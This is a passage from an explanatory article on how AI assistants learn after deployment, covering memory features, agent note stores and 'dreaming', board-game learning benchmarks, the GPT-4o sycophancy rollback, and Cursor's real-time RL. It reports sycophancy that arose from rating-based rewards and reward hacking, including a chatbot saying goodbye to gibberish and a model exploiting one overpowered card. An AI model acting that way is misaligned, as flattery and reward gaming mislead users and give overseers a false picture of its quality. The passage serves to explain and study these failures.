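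Memory can also preserve a user's mistake and lose the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They ran each conversation through one of three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their own products, then asked a model a question that someone with the misconception would get wrong. They measured the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without any context but now answered as the user would.

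The moral questions came from stories where people largely agree about the right behaviour. On these, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation in its context. With the memory system Mem0, it switched 41.2% of the time, although Mem0 added only about 47 tokens of text. On the science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The main cause seems to be that the memory systems tend to store what the user said and drop what the assistant replied. With Mem0, the rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% when the assistant had challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, but it fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake. The way the software presents the text to the model matters too. Giving the model the whole conversation, but with the instructions that normally accompany memories, raised the rate on moral questions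 from 12.6% to 21.4%.

In the same study, replacing Mem0's extracted facts with a short prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. ChatGPT's change from a list to a prose profile might help for the same reason, but neither Bensal and colleagues nor the other studies of agreeableness described here tested ChatGPT's memory. The researchers supplied the profiles or memories themselves.

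The programmer's correction of scipy.histogram has a better chance of being remembered than the corrections in this experiment, because the user typed it. When the assistant corrects the user, the user can improve the odds by acknowledging the correction in the chat ("I was wrong about that"). Someone who suspects that memory is affecting an answer can also ask the same question in a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. Because answers vary anyway, a difference that persists over several attempts is stronger evidence than a difference in a single comparison.

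### What users can see, correct and delete

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, describes a summary page where users can read the profile and type corrections. They can also correct ChatGPT in a chat. A list of sources below some answers shows which past chats, memories, files or emails contributed to them. The summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use, and the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a detail up less often but does not delete it.

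Deleting a chat may leave a memory in place because ChatGPT stores saved memories, such as "the user is vegetarian", separately from the chats they came from. If the user deletes the memory but keeps the chat, the background process can find the detail there again. To remove something fully, a user has to delete both the memory and the original chat, and check archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to go through, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

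An audit of free accounts in June and July 2026 suggests that these controls work only in part. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough to be hard for a model to guess, and worked the details into ordinary conversations with five products. They then deleted the chats but left memory on. ChatGPT could still produce 67 of the 83 details, of which its visible memory listed only 33. After they also deleted the memories and waited 48 hours, an average of 17.8% of ChatGPT's replies to questions about the details still revealed one. Some of this may have been delay, since the wait was short compared with OpenAI's 30 days, and two invented people are a small sample. OpenAI was also just bringing its new system to free users, so the results may not describe how it works now.

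Claude and Gemini have similar features, and Pulipaka and colleagues describe all three products as adding stored text to the context. ChatGPT may extract memories at every turn, while Claude did so at the end of a session when Anthropic introduced the feature in 2025. In the audit, both Claude and Gemini retained less than ChatGPT. Claude kept 26 of the 83 details and showed 21 of them in its visible memory. Gemini kept 28 and showed none. After full deletion, 2.1% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Gemini's still revealed a detail.

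## Agents that keep notes on past mistakes

ChatGPT's memory mostly holds facts about the user. A model can also keep notes about its own work, including what went wrong. This is most useful for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps by running programs and opening files or websites. An agent that spends ten minutes discovering that SciPy has removed scipy.histogram could write this down, so that the next agent that has to sort measurements into bins doesn't have to rediscover it. The model's weights don't change, so the note has to reach the context of a later session and affect what the model does there.

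Anthropic sells companies a service of this kind, and some customers report very large gains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tests a similar ability with a board game and publishes its methods in much more detail.

### Memory and dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a platform on which companies build agents that run on Claude. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the memory as ordinary files, which agents read and edit with the same tools they use for other work. The files are grouped into memory stores. Developers decide which agents can use a store and whether they can write to it. For example, a company might have one store that all its agents can read but not change, and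 a separate store for each user that agents can also edit. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can go back to an earlier version.

Agents add to a store of notes as they work. Over many sessions, the store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, according to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a process that cleans it up. Anthropic introduced this process in May 2026 and calls it dreaming. OpenAI uses the same name for the process behind ChatGPT's profile of its user.

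In a dream, a Claude model chosen by the developer reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest information and adds patterns it found across sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists recurring mistakes and methods that several agents arrived at separately as examples of these patterns. The job usually takes minutes or tens of minutes. It never changes the original store, so the developer can compare the two, edit individual entries, and then either attach the new store to later sessions or delete it.

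Anthropic lets developers choose between approving the changes and having dreaming update the memory automatically. Since each dream writes to a separate store, an automatic update presumably means that software attaches the new store before anyone has read it. A proper review takes some work, because an entry such as "the export tool fails on large files" may look reasonable and still be wrong, and the reviewer has to search the transcripts for the evidence.

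Suppose the programmer's company runs several agents. Three of them crashed on scipy.histogram last week, but only one made a note of it. A dream that reads all three transcripts can find the repeated crash and write a single entry about it. Once a developer attaches the new store, an agent that has never used SciPy can read that entry in its first session. The entry doesn't help other companies, or agents in the same company that lack access to the store.

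A dream can also leave out the lesson. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer instructs the dreaming model to "ignore one-off debugging notes", which might exclude a note about a function that had crashed only one agent. A dream can't find mistakes that leave no trace in the transcripts. If a client notices a wrong figure in a report a month later, somebody has to tell an agent about it or write it into the store.

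### What customers have reported

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses Managed Agents for work such as drafting long documents. Anthropic reports that in Harvey's own tests, completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks or Harvey's criteria for completion. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate must have been about 17% or less, so the agents failed to complete most of the test tasks without dreaming.

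The agents' notes included workarounds for particular file types and tools, which may explain the size of the gain. An agent that can't open a certain kind of file may fail every time until it has a note that explains how. A sixfold gain is possible only when the starting success rate is low, since an agent that already completes 80% of its tasks can improve by at most a quarter.

In Anthropic's announcement of the memory feature, which doesn't cover dreaming, the Japanese internet company Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less delay. Anthropic doesn't define a first-pass error or say what Rakuten compared its agents with. If Rakuten compared them with the same agents a few weeks earlier, a newer model or better instructions could explain part of the change. If the agents were repeating the same tasks, their notes may have contained the answers. Anthropic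 also chose which customers to feature. The results are decent evidence that notes can remove recurring errors, but a poor guide to what another company should expect.

*SCLATE* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using a platform that simulates 30 workdays. It tested ten models with several kinds of memory, and every kind did better than none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered its score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

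The software around the model also affected the success rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 59.8% of tasks in a program called Hermes and 46.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code, using each program's built-in notes. The researchers attribute the difference to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that makes the agent verify its work after using a tool.

### Learning a board game from notes

In Epoch AI's benchmark, a model plays the same part of the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. The player explores a wilderness and completes missions, mostly by playing cards. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training, and it requires very little spatial reasoning. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

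The first eight games are practice. The model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. It is told this at the start but has to discover the objectives itself. It has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards.

The weights stay the same through all ten games. For most models, a process called compaction shortens the history each time the context reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per game. Specific lessons are sure to survive compaction only if the model has written them in a folder of notes, which it can read and edit throughout.

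A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, because a strong model may play well from the first game. Epoch AI therefore also calculates

learning score = S(10) − S(2)

where S(10) is the better of the last two results in a ten-game run, and S(2) is the better result in a separate run of only two games, in which the model knows that both count.

As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no improvement when Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 games in a row, under an earlier scoring method. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

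The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, a basic part of the game. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when no cards are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and can play about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and can play about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 points, enough for 7.7 rounds, and neither improved with practice. They also tried few kinds of deck, even though the practice games didn't count and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

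Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, found in July that the models left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models do this unprompted. Dreaming is this kind of reorganisation, so a company's agents might learn more than the same models do in EBR-bench.

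By late 2026, models had begun to learn from practice. At the time of the July audit, Epoch AI's learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou later reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

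Epoch AI ran the human comparison in July and August 2026. It recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed long enough to be included, and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They had ten games, the same information as the models and a similar text interface. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

Epoch AI couldn't measure human learning in the same way, since a person who has played two games can't start afresh for a ten-game run, so it compared each person's first two games with their last two. This may overstate human learning, because participants knew that the early games didn't count, although Epoch AI found no sign in the records that anybody took them less seriously. It may also understate human learning, because some participants already knew the game and had less to learn. With only 13 people, "almost as much as humans" is a rough comparison, but the result is still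 a large change from no improvement in July.

A single discovery can also look like general improvement. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue. If a company's agents suddenly improve, they may have found one good trick that works only on some tasks.

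### Whether agents use the lessons they write

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use their stored lessons by damaging the text and watching whether performance fell. They distinguish raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier success, from condensed experience, the general rules that a model draws from its successes and failures. The agent's answer comes from

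p(answer | task, R, C, weights)

where R is the raw records and C is the condensed rules. If an agent really uses the rules, ruining them should make it do worse.

The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also garbled the rules, or replaced them with strings of symbols or with irrelevant statements such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." They worked with 13 models and four systems for storing experience, one of which, G-Memory, gives a team of agents a shared memory. These are some of the results for G-Memory on 134 simulated household tasks, using the large open model Qwen3-235B:

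| Change to the shared memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Rules replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| Records of the agents' own attempts emptied | 71.6% |
| Curated example records replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |

The team completed one fewer task out of 134 when the researchers turned the rules into gibberish, and 41 fewer when they swapped the example records. GPT-5.2's success rate also fell, from 75.4% to 47.0%, when the researchers shuffled the steps in the agents' own records, but changing the rules made little difference.

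In another system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53 of 100 questions correctly with intact rules and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones. Chance could produce differences of that size, so the rules may still have had a small effect. The garbled rules are also weaker evidence than the symbols, because most of the original wording is still readable in the researchers' example.

Agents using ReasoningBank, a system that stores only rules, did worse at tasks on websites when Zhao and colleagues removed the rules, but did about as well with nonsense as with the real rules. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any text in that position. If a company switches on notes and gets better results, it can't be sure that the lessons in them are responsible. This objection applies less to Epoch AI's learning score, since the models could also take notes in the two-game runs.

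Zhao and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents neglect their rules. The model can already answer some knowledge questions without them. The models also seem to give much more weight to the text of the current task than to stored rules. And many of the rules are vague. One is to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway.

A note that SciPy has removed scipy.histogram is different, because it gives the model information it may not have. GPT-4o mini usually followed such notes in the test by Ashik and colleagues. Results on EBR-bench also suggest that specific notes work better. When Epoch AI gave models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions raised scores further.

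Agents sometimes follow a note when they shouldn't. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a customer asked how much money to expect back from a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent had a note to avoid opening an order's details if the total was already visible, which may have saved time on an earlier task. It followed the note and answered $2,126.32 without checking the details. Without any notes, it opened the details of the right order and correctly answered $365.42.

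Dreaming turns session transcripts into shorter notes, but the agents in these experiments used short general rules least. A company could keep a few complete records of successful sessions in the store alongside the rules. But more raw history isn't always better. In EBR-bench, when the history was compacted earlier, at 250,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher.

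### Gaining new skills and keeping old ones

Adding a note doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, as training can, but it can make older notes harder to find. An agent with a large store reads only some of its notes for each task, so it may read a new note instead of an older, more useful one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that written memory shifts the conflict between learning and remembering but doesn't remove it. A system that saves everything learns quickly but accumulates duplicates and contradictions.

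Measuring both sides of this conflict takes a carefully designed test. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Some sequences were designed so that later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions. Others, like those in many existing benchmarks, did not guarantee this. The first kind showed clear differences in how well various memory designs help an agent gain new skills. On the second kind, and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

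EBR-bench is an extreme case of reusable experience because the model plays the same five in-game days every time. A payroll job that an agent does every month is similar. An agent's notes are a good reason to trust it more on such work, especially if the user can open them and find the relevant lesson, but a weaker reason to trust it with an unfamiliar job.

### Shared notes can spread bad lessons

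Agents that share a store also share the mistakes in it. If one agent wrongly records that a database is unavailable on Mondays, and a dream keeps that entry, every agent with access to the store may start avoiding the database.

Even a correct lesson can do harm if agents apply it too widely. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent stores skills while repairing code over twelve rounds in which the same families of problems recur. The researchers changed only which tasks each skill was available for, and this determined whether a skill that was useful for one family of problems improved or harmed overall performance. For example, a note to use numpy.histogram is safe in a project that uses NumPy but could break one that doesn't have the library installed.

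Notes can also get worse when a model keeps rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model wrote from a whole batch of experience at once with notes that it updated as the experience arrived. Agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with the continuously updated notes. If several agents relied on the same notes, a loss like that would affect all of them.

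A single dream over 100 sessions is closer to the whole-batch method. But a company that runs a dream every night, starting from the previous night's store, is updating its notes continuously. If the notes seem to be getting worse, a developer can start again by giving the dreaming model an empty store and up to 100 of the original transcripts.

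## GPT-4o in April 2025, when users' ratings helped retrain a shared model

Users' reactions can help shape the weights that everyone shares, whereas notes in a memory store help only the agents that can read them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

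### From a rating to a new model

When someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer, OpenAI may use the rating and the whole conversation to train a later version of the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, describes that training. The company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good responses written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

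OpenAI's account doesn't explain how a thumbs-up becomes a reward, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process at Meta in detail. People can attach a heart emoji to replies from Meta's chatbot, though only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They used this data to train a reward model, a separate, smaller model that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. Reinforcement learning needs these estimates because the chatbot writes new replies during training that no user has rated.

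Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users.

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training program reinforced the one that a reward model scored highest. About 10,000 steps took one to two days on 256 specialised chips. Two other reward models, based on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety.

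OpenAI then runs automatic tests of the new weights on fixed sets of questions, checks safety, and has experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one. If OpenAI is satisfied, it releases the new version to everyone else.

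### How an extra reward can change which answer wins

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a user mockingly asked the new GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. It replied that the idea "has potential". A more candid answer would have been that people mostly prefer their cereal crisp. Suppose that training scores both answers with

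total reward = q + w × u

where q is a score for quality, u is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on users' ratings. With invented scores, the totals are:

| | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, q | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted thumbs-up, u | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total if w = 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total if w = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Total if w = 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

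The candid answer has the higher total score until w, the weight on ratings, exceeds the gap in quality divided by the gap in approval, which here is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. At w = 0.4, reinforcement learning makes the agreeable answer more likely, even though its quality score is lower.

With the same numbers, two changes can do damage together even if a team that tested each one separately would have found no problem. When ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still wins. If a second change favoured the agreeable answer by the same amount, the totals would be those in the bottom row, where the agreeable answer wins.

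Users often prefer the better answer, and when they do, no amount of weight on their ratings would rank the worse answer above it. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated. The risk is greatest when approval and quality diverge, for example when a user is wrong or badly wants to hear "yes".

The Meta experiment varied this kind of weight on a real chatbot. (It gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the arithmetic was less simple than in the formula above.) The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. They then tried each version on at least a million prompts from users:

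| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Both changes are relative to the version with no weight on hearts. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in every reply to a user who had typed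 gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose.

### The April update

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, one change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

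The combined version did well in most tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and tried the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on some of ChatGPT's users. Those users preferred the answers of a version that OpenAI called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

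OpenAI's good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for answers that get a thumbs-up. Good results showed that the training had worked as designed, but a model that had learned to flatter users would also have got them.

OpenAI wrote that some of the people who tested the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. The tests OpenAI required a model to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

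OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI found that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version of the weights, which took about 24 hours. A prompt could reduce the problem but probably not remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

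Restoring the old weights undid the whole update, presumably including any changes that had worked. The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

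OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term reactions and would revise its use of feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

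The later results suggest that at least some of this helped. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke bad answers, the main model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In what OpenAI called preliminary measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI made all these measurements on its own scale, but the differences are large.

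OpenAI also kept using people's behaviour as a training signal. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' switches between models, their preferences, and measured correctness.

### How much OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI stated as fact that it had added a reward based on users' ratings, had no release test for sycophancy, and had overruled some testers. It was more cautious about why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each of the combined changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

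Training the same model again without the ratings would test this directly, by showing whether the flattery disappears, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They write that teams at OpenAI found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't describe the analysis behind this conclusion.

The Meta experiment supports the general explanation, because its three versions differed only in how much weight they gave to heart reactions. But it used a different model and a different kind of reaction, and it measured tone and helpfulness, not whether the chatbot agreed with false claims. Users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's behavior in April, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

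It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Simon Willison, a software developer, was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used ratings this way before, despite collecting them for years. He inferred this from OpenAI's description of the reward as "additional", in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). But OpenAI's first account had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models to behave, so ratings may have affected earlier versions in some other way.

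### Why one rating doesn't fix one error

Suppose the programmer whose code crashed gives a thumbs-down to the answer that recommended scipy.histogram. There are several reasons to doubt that this will make ChatGPT stop recommending the function, even eventually.

The rating applies to a whole answer, so a thumbs-down could mean that the code crashed, the explanation was too long or the tone was irritating. A reward model can learn what people tend to dislike only from many rated answers. The programmer's rating is one of a very large number and may have no noticeable effect by itself. At most, it might contribute to a general lesson, such as that people dislike code that fails.

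Missing feedback can also be misleading. In the Meta experiment, a reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer to someone who never uses emojis got the same label as a bad one.

People also often rate an answer before they know whether it is right. Someone who asks how to sort measurements into bins may give a clear answer a thumbs-up an hour before running the code. Someone with a false belief may give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects it. Reward models trained on people's preferences have the same weakness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which such models often scored a convincing answer that affirmed a common misconception above a more accurate one. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. Their reward model sometimes gave a chatbot a lower score for correctly declining a request, because users rarely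 respond to a refusal with a heart.

Many ratings and corrections never reach training. Companies select and filter their data, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. The rest take time to affect a model. GPT-4o's major updates came every two or three months on average, although Cursor now retrains its coding model on its users' reactions several times a day.

A few processes come closer to correcting particular errors. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate or otherwise poor, and suggest better ones. If a reviewer wrote an answer that used numpy.histogram, the model would have a correct example to learn from, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide. But the reviewer would have to see that chat and know about the change.

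OpenAI also uses reported errors as test cases. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had newer models answer again. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 did. But it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall on the same conversations, because avoiding the old mistake did not always mean answering correctly. The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-5.5 if some of the flagged errors were its own. And since these conversations served as a test, the result doesn't show that anyone's report caused the improvement.

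A thumbs-down is still worth giving because it can help OpenAI notice a widespread problem, but it isn't a reason for the programmer to expect a better answer about SciPy next week. A note in ChatGPT's memory would be more likely to improve that answer.

### Which conversations companies may use for training

Whether a conversation can contribute to later training depends first on the account and its settings. These were the main rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the second half of 2026:

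| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | On | Users choose when they sign up | On for users aged 18 or over |
| How to opt out | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" under Privacy | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise a 30-day period applies | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
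| Business accounts | Not used unless the organisation opts in | Outside the consumer training policy | Separate terms; an administrator controls the settings |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* sets out most of the rules for ChatGPT. Opting out of training doesn't delete old chats, and leaving the training setting on allows OpenAI to use more than the chats. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may also train on saved memories. The 30-day limit for deleted chats doesn't cover chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's identity or must keep for legal or security reasons. OpenAI sets no fixed limit for information that has entered its training data, and keeps it as long as "reasonably necessary".

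Anthropic introduced its current system in 2025. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, new users choose during sign-up whether to allow training on their chats, and existing users had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, a comparison of five products, found no published statement of whether the training switch starts on or off. Vonk also found that paying for a personal plan did not change the training default for any of the five, and admitted using these tools every day without knowing that the switches existed.

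The 2025 change didn't apply to Claude's business, government and education products or to developers who connect to the model directly. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* takes this to mean that those accounts won't contribute training data. Even when a personal account has training turned off, Anthropic may train misuse-detection models on conversations that its safety systems have flagged.

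Gemini users can change the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three or 36, or turn off automatic deletion. Deleting a chat doesn't remove any copy a human reviewer has already seen, because Google disconnects that copy from the account and keeps it for up to three years. With Keep Activity off, Google still stores new chats for 72 hours but doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback.

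If someone has opted out of training and then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A Gemini user who sends feedback with Keep Activity off also shares the last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them. When a user rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's identity, and may train on it. This seems to apply whatever the user's training setting is. A person who wants to report one wrong sentence may therefore want to check what else is in the conversation before clicking.

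If a person opts out later, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs that have already started.

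## Cursor's Composer, a coding model retrained on its users several times a day

OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart, so a user's rating could take a long time to have any effect. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, announced that it had cut this delay to about five hours for Composer, its own coding agent. Programmers give Composer a task in the editor, and it reads their files, runs commands and edits their code. Cursor may since have stopped retraining Composer this often. SpaceX completed a $60 billion takeover of Cursor in August and renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

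### The five-hour cycle

Composer gets most of its reinforcement learning before release, in simulated sessions. Cursor sets up a copy of a software project, gives the model a task and scores the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore added a stage of training on real sessions, which it calls real-time RL.

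Each cycle starts with one checkpoint that Cursor serves to users through Auto, a setting in which the software chooses the model. The editor records how people react to Composer's work, for example whether they keep an edit or complain in their next message. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If no test results drop significantly, Cursor releases the checkpoint and collects users' reactions to it for the next cycle.

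Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but Cursor sends its servers only the changes when it updates the model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which helps run the model, says each training step changes only some of the weights. The changes may be 20 times smaller than the full model, and a server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

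### An earlier test on autocomplete

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

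0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this reward should therefore show nothing when the chance is lower. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether Tab jumps to another place in the code.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab had mostly learned to leave out bad suggestions, which is useful but different from learning to write better code.

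### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

The training method rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem. In a simple form,

slope of average reward = average of [reward × slope of log p(answer | context, weights)]

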